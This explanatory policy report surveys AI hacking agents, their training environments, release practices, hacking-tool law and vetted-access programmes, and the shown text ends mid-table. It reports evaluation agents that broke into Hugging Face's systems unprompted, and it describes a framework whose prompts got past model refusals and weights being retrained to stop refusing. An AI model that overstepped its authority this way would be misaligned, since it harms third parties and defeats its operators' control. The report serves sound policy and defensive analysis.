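# Whether to publish, restrict or export-control AI hacking agents and the environments that train them

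## What is being released: environments, trained policies, frameworks and models

AI hacking agents are programs that choose and carry out the steps of an attack on a computer network with little or no human direction. Universities, companies and defence laboratories build them, and many publish parts of their work, such as the simulated networks in which agents practise, the software that connects an agent to its tools, and sometimes the trained agents themselves. Defenders use this material to test their own systems and develop automatic defences, but attackers can download it too. The policy dispute is about whether such software should be open to everyone, limited to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, or subject to the export controls that states apply to weapons and other sensitive goods.

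Decisions about release are difficult partly because the word "release" can refer to a toy network in which no real attack can happen, or to a capable model with everything it needs to attack a company. An argument that holds for one often fails for the other. Telling them apart takes some background in computer security and machine learning.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and penetration tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. Examples are a web page that shows one customer another customer's records and a database that still accepts its default password. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while it is undisclosed, because the software's makers have had no days to fix it. Once the flaw is public, they call it a one-day, and attackers can still use it because many owners are slow to install fixes.

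An exploit is code, or a procedure, that makes use of a vulnerability. Writing one can take an expert days, even when the vulnerability is already known. Free public collections of exploits, which long predate AI agents, shorten that work. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2019) describes the best known of them, the open-source Metasploit framework, which began in 2003 and lets users pick a ready-made exploit instead of writing their own.

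Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A tester gathers information about the network, uses a flaw to get into one machine, and works outward from there until the target is in reach or time runs out. The tester then writes a report so that the owner can repair the weaknesses. Unlike a list of flaws, this method shows whether several small weaknesses add up to a serious break-in. People usually want to automate it because it is slow and expensive. Schwartz cites a 2015 estimate by the network company Cisco of more than a million unfilled security jobs worldwide. Up to the report, the only difference between a tester's actions and a criminal's may be the owner's permission, which software cannot reliably detect.

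### How an agent learns to attack

Most of the early hacking agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, guided by a numerical score. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard loop. At each step the agent selects an action and receives an observation and a reward. Over many steps it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, with the aim of maximizing the expected sum of rewards. This sum is G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

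An environment might simulate a network of three machines: a public web server, a staff computer, and a database of customer records that outsiders cannot reach directly. The state is the complete condition of this network at one moment, including what software each machine runs, where the flaws are, and which machines the agent controls. The agent sees only the results of its own actions and has to find out the rest of the state by probing, as a human tester would.

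*NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026), a recent simulator from Belgium's Royal Military Academy and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has the agent choose from a list of scans, exploits and steps that raise its privileges on a machine it has already entered. There are four kinds of scan, plus one exploit or privilege step for each pairing of an operating system with a flawed program. With two operating systems and three flawed programs, there are 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 actions per machine. The three-machine network then has 30 possible actions and a network of 40 machines has 400, most of them useless at any given moment.

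Suppose the reward works as follows: the agent loses 1 point for every action, gains 5 for each newly found machine, and gains 100 for full control of the database. (The scheme follows Simon and colleagues; the numbers are only for illustration.) An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent controls the database or runs out of steps. The network then resets. Ignoring γ, an agent that finds all three machines and takes the database in ten actions scores 100 + 15 − 10 = 105. An agent that needs 60 actions to do the same scores 55, and one that spends 60 actions and finds only the web server scores −55. After each batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the choices that led to high scores more likely.

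Microsoft describes a similar toy network whose shortest solution took about 20 actions. A human player needed about 50 on a first attempt, and an agent that picked actions at random was still being blocked by firewalls and trying wrong passwords after several hundred. An agent that sees the same network every time can memorise the route, so Simon and colleagues generate a new network for each episode.

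All of this depends on an automatic check of success. In a simulator this is easy, because the program can look up its own state. With real software the environment needs evidence, such as a random string hidden in the database that an agent could report only after getting in. Such a check can grade a million attempts without a human, and the resulting scores can be used to train agents as well as to rank them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists several systems that use capture-the-flag platforms in this way. Capture-the-flag contests are hacking competitions in which a hidden string proves the break-in. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Whether a published environment is a test or a training ground therefore depends on what the downloader does with it.

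### What a release can contain

Seven components turn up in public releases, alone or together.

| Component | What it holds | What a downloader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulator | A model of a network in which flaws are entries in a table and no attack code runs | Train attacking or defending agents quickly, on networks that do not exist |
| Cyber range | An isolated network of physical or virtual machines running real, flawed software | Rehearse attacks or test defences on targets that behave like an organisation's network |
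| Benchmark with scoring code | Fixed tasks and a program that grades each attempt | Compare agents, or use the grades as a training signal |
| Recorded attack traces | Step-by-step logs of attempts, usually the successful ones | Train a model by imitation, or read how an agent used a particular flaw |
| Trained policy | The learned numbers that turn an observation into the next action | Run the attacker at once, in settings like the one it learned in |
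| Agent framework | The tools, memory and control loop around a language model | Connect a model of one's choice to the tools and give it a target |
| Model weights | All the learned numbers of a language model | Run it out of its maker's sight, and retrain it |

Abstract simulators came first. Schwartz built the open-source Network Attack Simulator, or NASim, for an honours degree at the University of Queensland in 2018. It simplifies heavily. According to NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*, the agent receives the address of every machine in advance, which no real intruder would. Even so, it had little competition. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that in 2020 an undergraduate thesis project was still among the most advanced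 tools of its kind online.

In April 2021 Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, which simulates an intruder who already controls one machine and tries to spread to others. The simulator runs no machine code and represents a vulnerability only as a precondition, a probability of success and an outcome. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) presents this as a safeguard against misuse, saying that the simulator's "highly abstract nature prohibits direct application to real-world systems". The claim is fair as a description of the download, because an agent that has learned to apply flaw 3 to node 7 has not learned how to attack an actual server.

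How long that protection lasts depends on how hard it is to connect simulated actions to real ones, and an Australian defence laboratory had some evidence on this within months. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) presented a training environment, or "gym", with a simulator and an emulator behind one interface. In the simulator, an action changes a table of facts. In the emulator, the same action runs professional security tools against virtual machines. The laboratory trained 21 attacking agents in the simulator, on a network of three machines, and then ran each agent ten times in the emulator. Of the 210 runs, 139 (66 per cent) succeeded. Almost half the agents succeeded every time and four never did; in one failure, the agent had probably come to rely on a quirk of the simulator. The test was easy, because the three machines had well-known flaws, and the success rate is very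 weak evidence of how the agents would perform against a defended company. But the experiment shows that abstraction protects only until somebody builds the connecting layer, and that existing tools were enough to build one for a small case. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) later paired NASim with an emulator of its own.

CybORG was also an early case of partial release. Its simulator is open but its emulator is closed source, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field. A working group of TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published the simulator in August 2021 with the first CAGE Challenge, a competition to build agents that protect a network (TTCP CAGE working group, *Call for Submissions*, 2021). The package included attacking agents to practise against and one example defender. Three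 more CAGE Challenges followed, and the last, from February to May 2024, required several defending agents to coordinate. Researchers still use CybORG and build on NASim. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026), a May 2026 paper on automated attack testing, calls CybORG the standard benchmark for autonomous cyber agents, and NASimJax rebuilds NASim to run up to 80 times faster than earlier simulators. NASimJax still does not model specific catalogued flaws, data theft or any response from a defender.

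NetSecGame, which the Stratosphere Laboratory at the Czech Technical University in Prague released in January 2026, belongs to the same family. Its attacking agents learn to scan, exploit and steal data, while its defending agents learn to monitor and block. Stratosphere Laboratory's *NetSecGame* advertises the environment's speed, since a simulation runs millions of training steps in a fraction of the time virtual machines would need. The laboratory also publishes a companion collection of reference agents, some of which run on language models. The Czech Ministry of the Interior supports the parent project, which aims in part to let human defenders train against AI attackers.

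A cyber range uses real software and machines instead of an abstract model of a network. Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University published the largest open example, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, in June 2026. It includes 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities: 18 zero-days, 56 one-days and 36 that the team planted. It also has 8 company-like networks with 156 internal machines, 113 of which are decoys that lead nowhere. Some of the networks run anti-virus software or a simulated defender that reacts to noisy behaviour. Without hints, the strongest of the six systems tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex framework, solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks.

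The team released the ranges, the scoring pipeline and the full dataset. It reported the zero-days to the developers before including them, and in some cases waited for the fix. It argues that outsiders cannot watch for dangerous capabilities if only a few institutions own realistic ranges, and its comparison of benchmarks lists a 32-step range by the UK's AI Security Institute as closed. An attacker who downloaded the release would mostly gain practice. The flaws themselves matter less, although the one-days still work on systems whose owners have not updated them.

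Running such a test can also produce something more sensitive than the test itself. Agents in the Fudan study found working vulnerabilities that were not in the answer key, including a previously unknown one in a popular program for AI-generated media. Agents tested on *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile applications, found 23 previously unreported flaws. *MobileCybench* published the software that runs the tests, 13 application environments and 495 scoring probes. It withheld the agents' exploits and run logs, and it adds the remaining test cases as fixes are released. In this case the danger was mainly in the logs, and the environment could be published without them.

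Logs are also valuable because models can learn from them. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes 658 runnable contest challenges, from which a team at Monash University and Amazon's cloud division collected 486 verified logs of agents at work. Training on these logs improved the models on three public benchmarks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), from the same two institutions, used no environment. It had a language model reconstruct the steps from write-ups that contestants post after a competition, and training on the result also improved the models. A rule that covered only training environments would not apply to this method, which starts from public write-ups.

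Policies trained in the simulators are tiny compared with language models. CSET counted 20,938 parameters, the learned numbers in a neural network, across all the networks of the agent that won the second CAGE Challenge. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of human against AI defence, answered a standard question about release safeguards with "not applicable" because its attacker was a small learned policy on a synthetic graph, which seems right for that attacker. CSET's warning that offensive agents could do significant harm if leaked or stolen applies to a different kind of agent, one that learned on realistic machines and can act on them. The term "trained policy" covers both, so judging the risk requires knowing where the policy learned and what its actions connect to.

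In agents built on language models, the model is separate from the framework. The model proposes the next step, and the framework runs the tools, keeps the notes and feeds back the result. Liu and colleagues used Claude Code, a framework from the AI company Anthropic, with Anthropic's own model and with two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. A published framework's power will therefore change with every new model, even if its publisher does nothing further. Some frameworks are released as complete working systems. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ended a two-year contest that produced AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced them as open source for broad adoption.

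Unlike the other kinds of release, publishing model weights means giving up control over how the model is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, and the model can refuse them. In the Fudan tests, 12 runs with Claude Opus 4.7 stopped because the model refused on safety grounds. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, without the maker knowing. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle requests with both innocent and harmful uses, releases its tasks and code but no trained model, weights or system for automating attacks.

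### From full publication to secrecy

Each component can be released to a different degree. Anyone may download, copy and change AgentCyberRange's files. CyberDualEval is nearly as open, but its licence limits use to lawful and authorised safety research. Such terms guide honest users and give the owner grounds for complaint, but they do not prevent downloads. MobileCybench is an example of staged release, in which some parts are withheld until a particular date or event. CybORG was released without its emulator, and no later release of it has been promised.

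Under vetted access, the owner checks who users are and why they want access before granting it. The owner may then give approved users the files or keep the files on a server and let them work there. Keeping the files on a server lets the owner revoke access later by closing an account, which isn't possible once users have their own copies.

Some builders describe their software publicly but do not release it. CSET's 2023 table of detailed gyms had six entries, and three were closed: one from MITRE and the US National Security Agency, one from Canada's defence research agency, and one from a US national laboratory. Closed versions can also be built from open software, as when Apple adapted Microsoft's CyberBattleSim for defence and chose not to release the result. Other builders do not disclose that their software exists, so nobody can say how much of it there is.

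How openly something is released also has legal effects, since US export law generally does not cover "published" software, meaning software that anyone may obtain and pass on. But developers mostly decide for themselves what to release. The MobileCybench team says it weighed the dual-use risk as two earlier benchmark teams had done and, like them, chose to release. This is a reasonable custom among researchers, but no outside body had to agree. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) links the problem to older debates over disclosing flaws, releasing testing tools and teaching attack skills, and notes that designers of offensive tools have dealt with the dual-use tension since the 1990s.

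CSET recommends releasing and maintaining gyms or trained agents to draw researchers into defence, but in the same list it calls for "tight controls on the proliferation of agent technology and know-how". The two recommendations are compatible only if someone can specify which components should go to whom, and whether the authors, the companies that host the models and code, or governments have the authority to decide.

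## The case for publishing openly and punishing misuse

Many teams that build hacking agents publish them for anyone to download. Several say in a short ethics statement that they do so because people with networks to protect should have the tools to test them. The legal side of this view is that the state should punish people who break into networks without permission, and should punish toolmakers only if they meant to help with such break-ins.

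### The reasons publishers give

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They then released ARTEMIS, the agent framework they had built for the study. They acknowledge that open tools of this kind have long been contentious and give four reasons for releasing ARTEMIS, echoing the papers on two earlier benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

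Three papers give the same four reasons for publishing openly. First, the tools serve both attackers and defenders. Second, a release adds minimal risk beyond what attackers can already do, because other teams have released similar work and such tools are easy to build. Third, regulators need evidence of what agents can do. Fourth, other scientists need the code to check the results. This agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks, because Dan Boneh, Daniel Ho and Percy Liang co-wrote all three papers.

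The argument that open publication gives regulators better evidence has some merit. Lin and colleagues note that leading models were scoring around 50 per cent or less on the usual benchmarks while criminals were already using AI successfully in real attacks. A regulator who relied on those benchmarks would have underrated the risk. But publishing the results of the university study would inform a regulator almost as well as publishing the agent, so the case for releasing the code rests more on reproducibility.

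*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) makes the most detailed case for publishing openly. Existing systems bundle the agent's design, prompts and tools, so it is hard to tell which one produced a result. The Cochise framework is only 630 lines long, so researchers can read all of it and use it as a common baseline. Happe and Cito also released logs of its attacks on a test network, because running the network takes 48 to 64 gigabytes of memory and many students don't have a machine with that much.

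Another argument for open publication is that it would let more organisations afford security testing. Human testers are expensive and cannot work all the time, while autonomous commercial tools such as XBOW are closed and, according to Lin and colleagues, "inaccessible to many". The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour to run, or about $38,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks, while the average American penetration tester earns about $125,000. On this argument, keeping such agents closed leaves them with companies that can pay and attackers who build their own, while a small hospital or a town council goes without. The saving is real, but the price covers only the use of the models. Somebody still has to repair the flaws and weed out the false alarms, of which ARTEMIS raised more than the human testers did.

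Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *HackWorld*, published 36 deliberately flawed web applications for testing agents that operate a computer through its screen. They argue that defenders and policymakers need to understand what such agents can do, and that the applications run in isolated containers and do not target live systems. They also point to similar frameworks already released by others, and call their own "a natural progression rather than a novel risk". The containers protect outsiders during a test, but anyone who downloads the applications can still use them to train agents. Even so, HackWorld's added risk seems small because all 36 applications are hacking-contest challenges from collections that were already public.

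Happe and Cito argue that a framework as small as Cochise adds little, because the ability to attack comes from the language model, and the companies that run the strongest models increasingly restrict who may use them for attacks. They concede that readable code helps attackers too, but expect most attackers to keep using ready-made tools. Their argument has two gaps. First, Cochise also works with models on the user's own machine, where no company can restrict their use, and the paper lists support for smaller, open-weight models as a benefit of a framework. Second, anyone who downloads the logs can train another model on them.

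Not everyone in the field accepts this reasoning. Lin and colleagues cite three papers on hacking agents whose authors kept their code private.

### Laws against hacking tools

Breaking into a computer without permission is already a crime in most countries. Many also punish making or supplying tools for break-ins, so whether open publication is lawful there depends on how the law applies to tools that also have legitimate uses.

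The most influential model is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. It requires member states to criminalise producing, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but rejected this because they expected insurmountable problems of proof. They also rejected covering every tool and letting intent alone decide. They chose "primarily" as a compromise that "will usually exclude dual-use devices". The offence also requires direct intent that someone use the tool for a crime, and a separate paragraph exempts tools for authorised testing.

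Putting a program online counts as making it available under Article 6, and so can compiling a list of links to it. The article therefore covers publishing a hacking agent, and whether doing so is legal depends on the tool's purpose and the publisher's intent. A university can legally publish a framework for authorised tests, but someone who builds an agent for an extortion gang and sells it to them breaks the law.

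Germany's version, section 202c of the Criminal Code, alarmed security professionals when it came into force in 2007. It covers programs whose "purpose" is to spy on or intercept data, but gives courts no test for determining that purpose. Three people, including a security company manager and a university teacher, challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court declined to admit their complaints because it read the section as not applying to their work. On this reading, a program is covered only if its maker wrote or altered it to commit such crimes and that aim shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or marketing, so a program that is merely suitable for crime is not covered. Publishing ARTEMIS or Cochise in Germany would almost certainly be lawful on this reading.

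British law is riskier for publishers. Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act in 2006. The statute's text, *Computer misuse offences*, makes it an offence to supply an article either intending it to be used for computer crime or "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. A person who means no harm can still hold that belief. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) describes the security industry's concern that the broad wording could affect many useful research tools. The government published guidelines after the industry lobbied.

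The Act does not define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors in England and Wales, in its guidance *Computer Misuse Act*, that suspicion that someone might misuse the tool does not amount to belief. They should consider what the tool does and what thought the supplier gave to who would use it, such as whether it went to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals or was posted openly". Open release is therefore lawful in Britain, but it can count as evidence against the publisher.

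How much this matters depends on whether misuse has to be likely for each copy or for the tool as a whole. Suppose one downloader in a thousand is a criminal. Any single copy will almost certainly go to an honest user. But if 5,000 people download the tool, the chance that none of them is a criminal is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent, so a publisher who thinks about it will believe that somebody is going to misuse it. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance points towards the more lenient reading, because prosecutors should also ask whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes, has a substantial base of installations and is sold through legitimate channels. Those questions favour an established product such as Metasploit over a new research agent. The only offender convicted under section 3A in the guidance's sentencing examples had himself attacked university and police websites,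 which is very different from publishing a documented testing tool as a researcher.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, comes closest to punishing conduct alone. It deals chiefly with unauthorised access and damage, and has no general offence of making or publishing hacking tools. To convict a publisher of someone else's break-in, prosecutors would normally have to show a conspiracy or deliberate help with the crime, and posting code publicly is weak evidence of either. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that even the person who broke in knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

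### When nobody intended the break-in

All these laws depend on finding a person with a guilty mind, and a large break-in in July 2026 had no obvious one. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no one at OpenAI had told them to. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony given on 30 September by Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in.

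Lawyers disagree about whether existing law covers this. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was not the law to look to for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks repeated incidents change the answer, because a company that has seen its agents hack several times can hardly say it did not know they could. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports of the incident would make them read like a criminal indictment.

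A civil case is already testing one legal route. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. According to Liu, the group asked for a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, wants AI firms to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. By the evening of 1 October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of agents liable (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models'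 actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A week later, Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) described a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Ohm went further and urged strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was, at least where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The White House had just obtained safety commitments from AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding".

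The liability debate is mostly about companies whose own agents hack, but the rule Congress picks could decide whether researchers can keep releasing tools openly. Liability for reckless deployment suits the open-release view because it falls on whoever gave the agent its target. Liability for reckless design would give publishers a defence if they had tested the tool and documented its risks. Strict liability would be much harder on publishers, who cannot watch or stop the people using their code. When a user combines one team's framework with another company's model, a court would have to decide which of them "developed" the agent that did the damage.

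Punishing misuse also requires detecting it. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers do not know how often agents attack, because many incidents may never become public.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

If well-run networks can withstand AI attackers, open publication does less harm and there is less need for legal enforcement. Several experienced security people think they largely can. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne says that the recent incidents are serious, but that people are using them as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments" when businesses and open-source developers should be hardening their systems. Matt Hartman, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists familiar defences, such as watching what agents do, limiting their permissions and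 detecting odd behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin called it "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the swarm would persist or escape the police.

These arguments support open release less than they seem to. Hartman's measures are mostly ones a company applies to its own agents, and someone who downloads an open framework can leave them out. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says Anthropic's best models could not escape and run in the wild because they need what are in effect supercomputers. This answers fears of runaway AI well, but it does not apply to a published framework, which can run on a small machine and call a model hosted elsewhere.

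Evidence about the targets of attacks gives better support. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told the senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed the attacker towards the plant's control network and tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. According to Liu, Gaudette also testified that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. Basic security can therefore stop an AI-guided attack, but the organisations that lack it are often the poorer defenders whom open publication is supposed to help. A free testing agent is of limited use to them without staff to act on its findings.

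### How small steps add up

The weakest part of the case is the claim that a release adds little because others have already released something similar. Every publisher after the first can make this claim, and each new release becomes a precedent for the next. Ren and colleagues cite three earlier releases, including one by Happe and Cito, who have since published Cochise. Lin and colleagues follow the example of Cybench and BountyBench, and the MobileCybench team pointed to two earlier benchmarks.

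If every release increased the number of people able to break into a typical company by 3 per cent, each team could truthfully call its own contribution small. After 20 releases, there would be about 81 per cent more capable attackers (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81), an increase nobody decided to allow. These figures are invented, but any measure of marginal risk that resets its baseline to the present day for each release has this problem.

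The total can also stay small if all 20 tools do much the same thing, because the first then supplies nearly all the added capability. Whether precedent is a good excuse therefore depends on whether the new tool is better than the old ones. This is awkward for researchers, since a paper usually has to show an improvement to be worth publishing. Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS "significantly outperforms existing scaffolds", but write in their ethics statement that it adds minimal risk given other released work. They also found that two earlier frameworks refused the hacking task while ARTEMIS, using the same underlying models, did not. They attribute this to the framework and its prompts. Getting past refusals is a real gain for an attacker, even if much else in the release was already available.

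Their other reason for calling the risk minimal, that such tools are easy to build, is stronger. It does not depend on what anyone else has published, and Cochise, at 630 lines, is good evidence for it. But if attackers could easily build a tool, many defenders could too, so releasing it has less benefit as well as less risk. To claim a large benefit and a small risk, a publisher has to show that attackers already have equivalent tools and defenders do not. Happe and Cito come closest, because they expect criminals to keep using off-the-shelf software, but that would include any good agent that is free to download.

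The sum can also grow when nobody publishes anything because, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, later models may do considerably better with the same files. A publisher could account for both effects by testing a new tool together with everything released since a fixed earlier date, using the newest models, and comparing the result with what attackers had at that date. That is a lot of work for one research team, and a conference or funder that sees many such projects would be better placed to maintain the baseline and ask each new applicant how far the field has moved from it.

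## The case for partial release and vetted access

Some researchers want more work on AI hacking agents but do not want the strongest ones published. They think defenders need capable attackers to practise against, but that only vetted people should have access to the parts that would help criminals most. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their best models' hacking abilities in roughly this way since early 2026, so there is now some experience to judge the idea by.

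### Attacking agents in closed ranges

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this approach. Its first premise is that AI agents change the economics of hacking. A good exploit used to take so much skilled labour that criminals either reserved that work for a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to thousands. Less valuable targets were fairly safe because they weren't worth the effort. Agents remove that protection by making each attempt so cheap that attackers can profit even if most attempts fail.

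For example, suppose that breaking into a small firm earns a criminal $5,000. If the criminal hires a human specialist who charges $4,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time, he loses an average of $1,500 per attempt. If he uses an agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred tries, he makes an average profit of $40 per attempt. Against 10,000 firms, that comes to $400,000, even though 9,900 of the attacks fail.

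The second premise is that AI companies' safeguards will not prevent this. Developers filter training data, train models to refuse and screen their outputs, but these measures do not stop an attacker who has the weights. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that defenders should find out what agents can do before criminals do. The premise is weaker for criminals who depend on a company's servers, since the company can still close their accounts.

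Zhuo and colleagues make three proposals. First, researchers should build benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, because existing ones leave some out. Second, they should move from agents that follow a workflow written by experts to agents that learn from their own attempts in cyber ranges. Third, because this would produce much better attackers, each version of an agent should undergo standard tests and receive a release tier that determines where it may run. The strongest agents would run only in audited ranges, cut off from the internet, with a tamper-evident log of everything they do. Only defensive results, such as suggested patches and separate agents trained to detect and repair flaws, would leave these ranges.

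Anthropic already offers a limited form of access to one of its restricted models through a commercial product. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, which runs the model on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer cannot give the model instructions, and a person has to approve each repair. Anthropic argues that misuse is much less likely when users receive only a specific output.

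Offensive and defensive results are harder to separate than Zhuo and colleagues assume. A patch shows attackers where to look for the flaw on unpatched machines. Logs that could be used to train a defensive agent can also be used to train an offensive one, as Zhuo's earlier work on Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo demonstrated. Audited ranges also may not contain the agents tested in them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a cybersecurity evaluation, the kind of work that such ranges are supposed to make safe. Zhuo and colleagues also do not name anyone to audit the ranges or assign the tiers.

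They also write that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available" and that restricted models can leak. A plan that relies on restricted access is hard to reconcile with this unless it is meant only to provide a head start. Anthropic justifies its own restrictions this way, saying they give defenders time to fix flaws before criminals get similar models.

### What researchers hold back

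Research teams have already used milder versions of the same idea. The simplest is to describe an agent but withhold the means of running it. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit most of a small set of publicly known vulnerabilities. They left the agent's prompt out of the public paper and offered it on request. Other researchers evidently took the finding seriously even though the prompt was not public. Zhuo and colleagues cite this line of work, including a follow-up led by Yuxuan Zhu, as evidence that agents are already making attacks cheaper.

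Other teams publish the test but withhold records of what the agents did. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, compared specialised hacking frameworks with ordinary coding assistants on 104 deliberately flawed web applications. They released their test code, their prompts, a table of all 1,456 attempts and two redacted logs. They withheld the other logs because they would have amounted to a collection of ready-made attacks.

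Another option is to delay release. The MobileCybench team ties each delay to a fix, so the wait ends when the danger has shrunk. A company's delay can be more open-ended. In August 2026 OpenAI postponed its Astra model after safety tests found critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI alone decided when the standard safeguards were good enough, and customers could use Astra with them by mid-November.

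Licence terms are easier to enforce when the owner also controls access. OpenAI requires business customers in its vetted programme to use the models only for authorised defensive work, to keep their login details from outsiders, and to report suspected misuse immediately. Customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a violation, without the usual cap on their liability. OpenAI can suspend an account at its discretion and without a refund. A research team that attaches similar terms to a download would probably have to go to court to enforce them.

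### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet users

Anthropic started by giving its Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations it chose, so that they could find flaws in important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, launched in early April 2026 with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

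On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

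In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it announced a general release. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the public version, Fable 5, which blocks some high-risk requests and passes them to an older model. Since Anthropic judges its own safeguards, outsiders could not easily tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

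A US government order then interrupted access to Mythos, and some "trusted" American firms regained it after two weeks, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It then added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August OpenAI expanded a wider programme called Daybreak, and Trusted Access now operates under the Daybreak name.

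Anthropic and OpenAI both sort users into tiers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), and the help page that OpenAI updated in November.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business details, a description of the work, secure login |
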